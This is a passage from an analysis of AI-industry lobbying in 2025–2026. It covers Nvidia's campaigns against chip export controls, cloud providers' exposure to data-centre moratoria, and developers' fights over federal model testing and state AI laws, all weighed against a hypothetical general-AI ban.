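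The customers' support looks odd beside what they were telling investors. In October 2025 Amazon's chief executive said that the bottleneck might be electrical power, and Microsoft's finance chief said that her company had been short of space or power rather than processors. But a right of first refusal is worth having even when there is plenty to buy. Brookings argues that it would push prices down, because a foreign bidder would know that an American one could take the chips at the last minute. That would hurt Nvidia and help anyone who buys from it. (Amazon and Microsoft both give money to Brookings, which nevertheless published an argument against the act they supported.)

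By September, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was urging Senate Republicans to drop the act, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Huang met Trump and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The National (2025) reports that he pressed the senators to remove the provision. His meetings that day probably did not change the result, because Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported before 1 p.m. in Washington that negotiators had left the act out. Months of pressure from the White House explain the outcome better than one visit, although Nvidia also lobbied throughout those months.

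### Market share, self-reliance and shortage

Nvidia and its allies argued that export controls hurt the United States, and seldom appealed to the company's profits. Sacks wanted officials to ask whether each control would help American technology "dominate the world", and warned that poorer countries could end up using Huawei's chips and Chinese models. On this view, selling American chips abroad keeps buyers dependent on American technology and pays for research into future chips.

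John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, used the same goal to argue against the sales. Moolenaar (2025) told the commerce secretary that giving China "potentially millions of chips" far better than its own would undermine American dominance. Cass, an economist at the conservative group American Compass, told a House hearing in January 2026 that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security, then disclosed that he had copied the sentence from the Trump administration. Both sides could quote the White House because it wanted American chips used everywhere but also wanted to keep China behind.

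A related claim was that controls push China to do without American suppliers, which CSIS had warned of as "designing out" in early 2023. Pottinger (2026), testimony by a former deputy national security adviser, gives some evidence against the claim. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called in October 2025 for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, and in December, the same month Trump offered to sell the H200, Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion in subsidies. Beijing therefore seems to want its own chip industry whether or not Washington sells to it, though a control still helps Huawei by removing its best competitor.

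Huang's remark that China has all the chips it needs is harder to accept, because the smuggling of Nvidia chips into the country suggests that buyers there cannot get what they need from domestic suppliers. *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, turned up in a Shanghai data centre in November 2026. The following week Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China.

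Nvidia also argued that there was no shortage for the GAIN AI Act to solve. A White House official had said the same in July 2025, but the act's supporters, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025), said that it would relieve shortages at home. If Nvidia was right, it could easily have certified that it had no backlog, so its fierce opposition is hard to explain by the shortage argument alone. Part of the explanation, according to Brookings, is that the bill defined a backlog by "standard" delivery times, which nobody could define precisely, and a regulator could always decide afterwards that the company should have foreseen a backlog.

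### What the lobbying cost

Nvidia's lobbying spending rose sevenfold in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Quiver Quantitative, which tracks disclosures, gives a figure for the quarter in which Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, and Nvidia's own filing (Nvidia, 2026) covers the next quarter.

| Period | Nvidia's federal lobbying | Chip measures under discussion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
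| 2024 | About $0.7 million | Biden-era controls | Worked out from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
| 2025, whole year | $4.9 million | Diffusion Rule, H20, GAIN AI Act, H200 | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
| October–December 2025 | $1.46 million | Chip Security Act, defence bill | Quiver Quantitative |
| January–March 2026 | $1.29 million | Chip Security Act, AI Overwatch Act, Remote Access Security Act, next defence bill | Nvidia |
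| April–June 2026 | $1.25 million | Preparations for the same defence bill | Issue One |

In the first quarter of 2026, five Nvidia lobbyists approached both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the White House science office about chip exports. Four of them had worked in government, including one who had been legislative director to Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman.

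These sums are tiny for Nvidia, which reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, or more than $1.25 million every two minutes. The H20 shipments it lost in a single quarter of 2025 would have brought in $2.5 billion, or about $1.9 billion after production costs at its usual margin. A year's lobbying at $4.9 million would pay for itself if it raised the chance of recovering one such quarter's sales by about 0.25 percentage points. That makes the chipmakers one of Olson's privileged groups. AMD, a smaller maker of AI chips, stood to gain from the same victories.

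Total lobbying spending does not explain who won, however. Amazon spent $17.9 million on lobbying in 2025 and Microsoft $9.4 million, together more than five times Nvidia's total, yet they lost on the GAIN AI Act. They had many other subjects to lobby on, and priority in buying chips mattered less to them than access to China did to Nvidia. The contest model predicts that a company will spend according to its stake in each issue, but annual totals do not separate spending by issue. Banks probably exaggerated when he told Huang at a hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million to fight "my bill", since that is roughly what Nvidia spent on all its lobbying in 2025.

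The filings probably also omit much of what gave Nvidia its influence. In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren complained that Huang had found time for a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, a trip to meet Xi and a private dinner with Republican senators, but had declined to testify in public. A smaller chip company that matched Nvidia's $4.9 million could not expect the same invitations.

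### The defence bill of 2026

The supporters of controls came back with more. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three measures into the next defence bill, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them as they stood in December:

- The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks champions, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
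- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict China's access to foreign machines for making chips, such as those of the Dutch company ASML. Negotiators softened it, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

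In September, Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The same approach had worked a year earlier. In November, news broke that Huang had had a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Huang told Congress that he had not believed she was a spy and did not believe he had given her confidential information. Within days, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026) reported that lawmakers and campaigners thought new chip laws were more likely. The Commerce Department also introduced a rule on overseas data centres, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the first policy response to the scandal.

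Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Trump had vouched for him. Nvidia then changed its approach, saying on 30 November that it would support efforts in Congress to set limits on chip transfers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). It also promised to make companies that rent out its chips use a tool to check who their users are and where they are. That comes close to what the Chip Security Act would require, and if the government accepted Nvidia's own software as the way to comply, the company would have helped to write the standard. A day later, Huang still argued against tighter controls in a written statement to two House committees.

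On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to attach all three measures to the defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, put the chance of at least a couple of them passing as high as 65 per cent. A Brookings scholar told the same outlet that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants its military spending. Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December, when EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reported that two House committees were pressing for an export-control law before the end of the year.

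The scandal drew ordinary voters' attention to chip exports, normally a subject for specialists, because it involved a billionaire and a suspected spy. The three measures were already on their way into the bill four months before the story broke, but the scandal probably made it politically damaging for the White House to take them out.

Nvidia also faced a well-funded opponent in its own industry. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, loses nothing when its Chinese rivals go without chips. It spent nearly $2 million on lobbying between April and June 2026, more than Nvidia did, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls first among the subjects of that lobbying. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,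 believes the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

### Huang on AI risk

Huang would almost certainly oppose a ban on general AI. In a July 2026 interview with Axios, he called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense", and said the same of forecasts that it will destroy half of American jobs. He urged Washington not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not happened, and to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. He also suggested that some AI companies talk about safety because they hope for rules that favour them.

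In September Huang told an investors' conference that there was so much talk of cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. A business professor in the same article thought Huang was a sincere optimist who also had chips to sell, but believed that fear was gaining ground against his view. If Huang is sincere, he would be a more persuasive opponent of a ban and harder to buy off.

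On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Huang wrote on X that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that the 400,000 chips were future revenue for Nvidia, which had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and held $99 billion in shares of its own customers. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns.

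The post made sense as salesmanship, but it could cause its author trouble under a ban. A prosecutor could quote the man who supplied a model's chips to show that the model met the ability test in the Sanders–Casar bill. The post also implies that a ban would destroy an existing business, which would give Nvidia an immediate loss, the kind companies fight hardest to prevent.

### How much of it was Nvidia's doing

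Nvidia's successes have relied on the president. He could withdraw the Diffusion Rule and license the H20 and the H200 on his own, and the company needed only to block a change in the case of the GAIN AI Act, which it did with his help. Nvidia has had much more trouble when it needed the support of many people at once, as in late 2026, when both parties in both chambers of Congress wanted controls.

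Nvidia's influence is hard to separate from Trump's own preferences. His administration wanted to sell American technology abroad and would probably have dropped the Diffusion Rule without being asked. The H20 is better evidence that lobbying mattered. The same officials who stopped sales of the chip to China in April 2025 allowed them again three months later, after Huang had argued for them. But the administration was also negotiating with Beijing on trade at the time and may have wanted a concession to offer. Huang's influence also had limits. In late 2025 Trump was open to selling China a weaker version of the Blackwell chip, but members of his cabinet objected, and a year later the H200 was still the best chip that Washington would license for sale there.

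Beijing could block the sales that any concession Nvidia won in Washington would allow. Lifting the controls was therefore worth less to Nvidia than the theory of lobbying would suggest, because its Chinese customers had found, or been told to find, other suppliers. Something similar could happen after a long ban on general AI. Hospitals and banks that had spent ten years building their work around narrow tools might not return quickly, and a developer deciding how much to spend on lobbying for repeal would have to allow for that. Nvidia kept lobbying anyway. It spent as much per quarter in the first half of 2026 as it had in 2025, while forecasting no sales of data-centre chips to China, because a few million dollars was a small sum to spend on keeping a claim to a market that might reopen.

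A ban passed by Congress would give Nvidia fewer chances to win changes than the export controls did, because no president could lift it alone. But the charters in the Sanders–Casar bill would be close to a licensing system, and Nvidia has shown that it can influence one. The defence bill's 30-day review was partly an attempt to take back discretion over export licences from the executive branch.

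### What a general-AI ban would cost a chipmaker

By late 2026 China was a small part of Nvidia's business. In its latest quarter, sales of less advanced chips there brought in $2.4 billion, between 2 and 3 per cent of the company's revenue. A ban on general AI would threaten its revenue from the rest of the world. How much is at risk depends on how many chips the permitted uses would still need.

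Suppose that Nvidia's sales fell in proportion to the demand that a ban removed. If narrow tools and other lawful work needed 85 per cent of the chips sold today, Nvidia would lose about $14 billion a quarter. The H20 would have brought in the same share of revenue in early 2025, and the company kept growing after losing those sales. If lawful work needed only half of the chips, the loss would be $48 billion a quarter. Even then, quarterly revenue would fall only to about its level a year earlier, $46.7 billion, though investors have priced Nvidia's shares, and suppliers have planned new factories, on the assumption that growth will continue.

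Barnett's cap on training would probably leave Nvidia near the better end of that range, because running existing models takes many chips. The precursor clause of the Sanders–Casar bill, read literally, could take some of those models off the market, which would reduce demand for chips. Nvidia would then lose both chip sales and some of the value of its $99 billion of shares in customers.

Microsoft and Amazon, which buy Nvidia's chips, split with it over the GAIN AI Act, which they backed because it would have moved chips from Chinese companies to American ones. A ban on general AI would bring them no extra chips and would leave them with data centres built for work that had become illegal, so they would have good reason to join Nvidia in pressing to lift it. The three companies together spent $32 million on lobbying in 2025.

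## Cloud providers: the fight over data-centre moratoria in 2026

Cloud providers spend heavily on data centres long before the rent has paid for them. Amazon plans to spend $2 billion on a site in Sunbury, Ohio, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026). Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026) reports that builders in Texas are at work on a 1,820-megawatt site and a 6,400-megawatt site, the second meant mostly to serve Anthropic. If a law prohibited the work a data centre was built for, the owner would have what economists call a stranded asset, with the debt still owed and perhaps no tenant.

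No government has done this to AI data centres, but in 2026 towns, states and members of Congress tried to stop companies from building new ones. Under these moratoria, as under a general-AI ban, a cloud provider loses growth it has already begun to pay for. Most supporters of the moratoria, however, worried about electricity bills and water rather than superintelligence. The moratoria also do not distinguish between a building that would run narrow tools and one that would train a general model.

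### What a provider would lose

Chips used to train models can usually also run finished ones. A provider's loss under a ban on training therefore depends on how much capacity it rents out for training and whether it can find other customers for that capacity.

Suppose a provider has $100 billion of data centres that bring in $40 billion a year. Loans and wear cost $25 billion a year whether or not anyone uses the chips, and power and staff cost another $5 billion at full use, which leaves a profit of $10 billion. If a law prohibits the training that fills a share *s* of the capacity, the provider loses $40 billion × *s* in revenue and saves $5 billion × *s* in running costs. If it rents out a share *r* of the freed capacity at the old price, then:

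profit = $10 billion − $35 billion × *s* × (1 − *r*)

| Share of capacity used for training | Yearly profit if the freed capacity stands idle | Yearly profit if half of it finds new customers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.5 billion | $8.25 billion |
| 30% | −$0.5 billion | $4.75 billion |
| 50% | −$7.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 70% | −$14.5 billion | −$2.25 billion |

If the freed capacity stays idle, the provider loses money when training had used more than 29 per cent of its chips. If the provider finds new customers for half of that capacity, the threshold rises to 57 per cent. A law that shut down the data centres would cost the provider $35 billion a year and leave it with a loss of $25 billion, whatever it had used the chips for.

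The right-hand column is probably too optimistic, because every provider would be looking for new customers at the same time. If this competition cut all prices by 10 per cent, the provider with 30 per cent in training would make $1.35 billion instead of $4.75 billion.

A provider that mostly runs finished models could therefore tolerate Barnett's cap on training, unlike one that depends on training contracts. But even a provider that only ran finished models would lose all its income if governments resorted to switching off the chips.

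Existing sites keep earning under a moratorium on new ones, and their owners can charge more as demand outgrows supply. In the example, a 10 per cent rise in prices would add $4 billion to the provider's yearly profit. If the provider also had half-built sites that cost $5 billion a year and earned nothing, it would be $1 billion a year worse off overall. A company with many finished data centres and few unfinished ones might gain. The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, still opposed a moratorium, which suggests that its members expected to gain more from growth than from scarcity.

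### The federal bill and the Democrats

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it with him and introduced a House version on 24 June. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine cosponsors.

The bill would stop the construction or upgrading of any data centre that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI work. Existing sites could keep running, but the ban on upgrading might prevent their owners from installing faster chips. A data centre that could never replace its chips would lose value each year, so the bill's effect on existing sites could be closer to a slow shutdown.

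Under the bill, the moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require federal officials to approve AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public. They would also have to stop new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills or receiving subsidies, and let the affected communities refuse them. Congress could instead simply repeal the moratorium, but either route would need a new law, so the moratorium's defenders would have the advantage of the status quo.

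New sites would also have to create union jobs at prevailing wages. This concession to construction unions is weak because they would lose work immediately and benefit only after the moratorium ended.

Building abroad would be difficult too. The Sanders bill would prohibit exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. The Commerce Department's rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, in force since 19 November 2026, is much narrower. A provider can avoid that rule's burden by turning those customers away, but under the bill it could not equip most foreign sites at all. Amazon and Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, which also put Chinese buyers at a disadvantage, so American cloud firms do not necessarily object to limits of that kind.

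Moderate Democrats attacked the moratorium on the day Sanders introduced it. Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia said it would simply let China move faster, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). Fox News reported that Sen. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called the idea "China First". Most lawmakers in both parties rejected it, according to an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and was still there at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

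Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates in August whether they supported a data-centre moratorium. Only Reps. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna expressed any support, and about half did not reply. Many of these politicians still wanted to be seen doing something about electricity bills. Gov. JB Pritzker of Illinois had revoked the industry's tax breaks, and two senators pointed to a bill that would make data centres pay for their own energy. This middle position gave voters part of what they wanted and let construction continue.

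The House passed a milder measure by a wide margin. It would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). On 30 September Senate Democrats blocked a bill on the same subject from Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican up for re-election. *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill* (Sivak and Merino, 2026) presents the block as an electoral tactic, which is plausible five weeks before a vote. Husted lost his seat to Sherrod Brown, who had called him "the face of data centers".

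Support for a data-centre moratorium grew after the election. News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on 17 November. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had made a similar call the week before, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

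### One paper mill in Maine

In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium on data centres. The bill would have stopped permits for those above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Nearly every Democratic legislator supported it, but Gov. Janet Mills, a Democrat who was running for the US Senate, vetoed it on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto.

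Mills agreed with the bill's aim. She said she would have signed it if legislators had exempted a $550 million project in the town of Jay, according to WRE News' *Maine Governor Vetoes Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026). The project would occupy a former paper mill, and Mills said the town and the surrounding region strongly supported it. Legislators had tried to exempt Jay and another town, Sanford, but the final bill exempted neither. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* reports that the state Chamber of Commerce asked for the veto. The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, replied that protecting one project put ratepayers and the electric grid across the state at risk.

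The result fits Olson's theory, since the benefit to one town outweighed a small risk to everyone else. But $550 million is modest for this industry, and a developer acting alone might well have failed. The governor could present her veto as help for a town that had lost its mill. Under a general-AI ban, towns with half-built sites would make similar requests. Exempting those sites would remove some opponents of the ban and leave the exempted companies with less competition.

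### New York acts first

New York's legislature passed a one-year data-centre moratorium on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Gov. Kathy Hochul did not sign it at once, and on 14 July she issued a narrower order that paused state environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more, compared with 20 in the bill. Her order was the first statewide moratorium to take effect.

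New York had almost no large data centres (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*), so few companies would lose existing business. But developers planned to build more. Linklaters, a law firm, reports that by May they had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, with more than 8 gigawatts of those requests arriving in 2025.

The construction industry objected at once. Thibault (2026), in *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first*, quotes a building expert who thought the order sent "a hell of a message". Matthew Aracich, who leads the building-trades council on Long Island, argued in *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums* (2026) that the state already had safeguards and that the pause would put Long Island at a disadvantage. In her announcement, Hochul also promised local governments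 a framework through which they could get millions of dollars from future sites, according to WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*.

The order expires when the state finishes its new rules, or after a year at the latest. Supporters of an existing policy usually have the advantage, but here opponents can simply wait while supporters have to win an extension. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would have the opposite effect. For a general-AI ban, an expiry date could matter as much as the size of either side's lobby.

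### Forty votes out of forty-one

Most restrictions have come from towns and counties. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders counted more than 100 local moratoria by March 2026. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved limits on future projects by about two to one. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) calls the vote the first of its kind. Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, then banned data centres permanently by 10,321 votes to 1,362. Only another public vote can lift that ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*, so a developer cannot get it lifted by persuading the city council.

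On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured restriction in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns that banned data centres above 25 megawatts and five that banned them outright. The four include Sunbury, where Amazon has its $2 billion plan. The five include Piqua, where Meta plans a site of up to 1.4 gigawatts. Piqua residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the site.

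The score exaggerates how one-sided opinion is. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so the votes mostly took place where opponents had already organised. Some of the measures were only advisory. Still, in a national NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

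Texas is the strongest counterexample to the idea that large investments protect an industry. Unlike New York, it had enormous sites under construction. Gov. Greg Abbott nevertheless told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt data-centre permits, and then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned on a moratorium. Goldman Sachs estimated after the election that the states likely to restrict data centres held about 45 per cent of planned US capacity.

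### Builders, unions and town halls

Cloud firms have useful allies in these fights. Contractors and construction unions want the work, which starts long before a data centre runs a model. Landowners can sell the site, utilities can sell the power, and local governments gain property tax. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that AI companies and unions formed a joint group in September 2026 to deal with governments over data centres. The group's backers include OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and SoftBank, and its first task is to stop states from blocking sites, according to *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026).

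Construction unions are valuable partners because they organised long ago for other reasons and have members in many electoral districts. But they don't speak for all workers. The Nevada Independent's *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (2026) reports that some unions in the state wanted more data centres while others wanted a moratorium. *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, describes a split between blue-collar workers who build the sites and white-collar workers who oppose them. It suggests that the building trades could use their position to demand job protection and a share of AI companies' profits. Defenders of a ban might win over some construction workers if they could offer them other projects.

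Local officials are less dependable allies than unions. They may want the tax revenue, but voters can turn against officials who act on that, as they did in Piqua. WTOP's *Nation’s first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine’s governor* (2026) reports that the industry had also argued against statewide moratoria by saying towns should decide for themselves. That argument was awkward after November, because the towns had decided against the industry.

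The companies have also tried to address the main grievance, rising electricity costs. In March, technology executives pledged at the White House to protect Americans from higher rates. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that critics considered the pledge unenforceable and that most Americans doubted it. Such a promise can reduce opposition only if people expect it to be kept, and power costs had already risen by 267 per cent in five years in some regions with many data centres.

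### Neighbours with a stake of their own

A family beside a proposed data centre may have a lot to lose, unlike the members of Olson's latent groups. It may face noise, a higher electricity bill and doubts about its water supply, and it knows which project to blame. Neighbours can also meet easily and notice who isn't helping. Environmental groups provided much of the national organisation. Food and Water Watch led more than 200 groups in asking Congress for a moratorium in December 2025, before any of its members had supported one.

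A company that can build elsewhere also has less at stake in any one town. Suppose a site is worth $200 million to a cloud provider, and 10,000 nearby households would each lose $5,000 from it, or $50 million in total. In the contest model with an elasticity of 1, the odds equal the ratio of the square roots of the two sides' total stakes, so the provider would win 67 per cent of the time. But if it could still make $190 million by building in the next county, it would have only $10 million at stake in the first town, and its chance of winning there would fall to 31 per cent.

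Companies that lose one site can look for another, which helps to explain why residents can beat some of the richest companies in the world. It also suggests that the companies will fight harder as bans spread and alternative sites disappear, and that they will turn to state governments and Congress, where one decision can apply to many towns. A national ban on general AI would leave them nowhere else in the country to go, so the full value of the business would be at stake from the start.

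People who live near data centres would not necessarily defend such a ban. Running finished models uses power and makes noise much as training them does, and Barnett's cap would let companies keep building data centres for running models. Residents who wanted fewer data centres might see little reason to fight for a law that allowed them. They would have a stronger reason if repeal meant that a developer would revive plans to build near their homes.

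## AI developers and investors: regulation fights in the United States, 2025–2026

A ban on general AI would outlaw the main product of the companies that develop it, so those companies and their investors would probably lead any campaign to lift it. In 2025 and 2026 they fought over much milder rules: whether the federal government should test new models before release, and whether states could pass their own AI laws. Two chief executives and a venture capitalist helped stop a federal testing plan by calling the president. The industry mostly lost when it needed a majority in the Senate or in a close election.

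### The order Trump did not sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company let only selected organisations use it. The White House then drafted an executive order on testing such models before release. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) describes the version that officials showed to companies on 19 May. Under this voluntary scheme, developers would submit certain advanced models to the government at least 90 days before release and give operators of critical infrastructure early access. The Treasury would run the reviews with help from the National Security Agency and others, and officials would have 60 days to devise a classified test to decide which models the order covered.

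OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Trump's planned executive order on AI, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). The article gives the review period as up to 90 days, a much lighter demand than a ban. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, reportedly said early in the week of the planned signing that he would not oppose the order. But between the evening of 20 May and the next morning, Trump spoke to Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but he called off the signing when some executives were already on their way to the ceremony. He told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

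According to a Politico report that Kahn cites, Sacks objected that a voluntary review would work like a licence in practice and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. He may well have been right, but the same objection could be made to almost any first step towards regulation. Developers who share his view would fight the charters in the Sanders–Casar bill much harder than a voluntary review.

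Many of Trump's supporters wanted the tests. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, and more than 60 other loyalists had signed a letter that week asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 79 per cent favoured government testing. But the decision on the order was Trump's alone, and its opponents could reach him.

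The calls were not the only reason it failed. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", and officials were still arguing over which agency should do the testing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Zuckerberg had said they could not attend the ceremony, which reportedly bothered Trump too. Still, he had been ready to hold the ceremony until the calls came. Nvidia's chief executive had similar success with the H20 chip. In both cases, Trump already leaned towards the answer the businessmen wanted.

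The victory freed the industry from government control only briefly. In June the administration effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it released its next model later that month. For part of that summer, developers faced something close to the licensing system that Sacks had wanted to prevent, but without written rules. By late July the administration had nearly finished a new framework for voluntary review, much like the one Trump had refused to sign. In October the White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the group commissioned a report on AI risk and asked an official to set up incident reporting, according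 to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as one provision of the much larger One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association supported the moratorium, arguing that companies needed one set of national rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. A five-year version in the Senate failed to win enough support, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

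That margin probably exaggerates the opposition. The House had accepted the longer version weeks earlier, and senators who liked the provision had little reason to support it on the record once it was certain to fail. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first supported the moratorium but then opposed it, warning that it could weaken protections for children and creators. Her state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

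The moratorium's opponents were much better organised than the general public. Governors and attorneys general have staff and regular contact with each other, and they were defending powers they already used. The status quo also favoured them, because the states kept their laws unless Congress acted. In the fight over Trump's order, the status quo favoured the industry, because there would be no new testing programme unless he signed.

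The industry and the White House kept trying to block state AI laws. Late in 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge those laws in court, which was about as far as he could go without Congress. In March 2026 the White House published a plan for Congress to override them, and Common Dreams reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the industry's largest campaign group, urged lawmakers to adopt it. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned on his defiance and won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

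By the autumn, members of both parties were working on bills that would combine federal safety rules with limits on state ones. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly working on one, but a deal still appeared to be a long way off in October (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Another was the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In November Trahan released an updated version with a "federal floor" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). In American law, a floor normally means a minimum standard that states may exceed. Neither bill had become law by late November.

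In a year and a half, the debate had moved from blocking state rules for ten years to writing federal rules that might leave many state rules alone. A campaign to repeal a general-AI ban passed by Congress would resemble this congressional fight more than the one over Trump's order, because the industry would again need majorities in both chambers. The campaign might do better if it proposed a regulator to replace the ban.

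### Two networks of donors

The industry had also prepared for the November 2026 elections. In August 2025 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future with about $100 million. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. A rival network, Public First, followed within months.

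| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under one national standard | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones |
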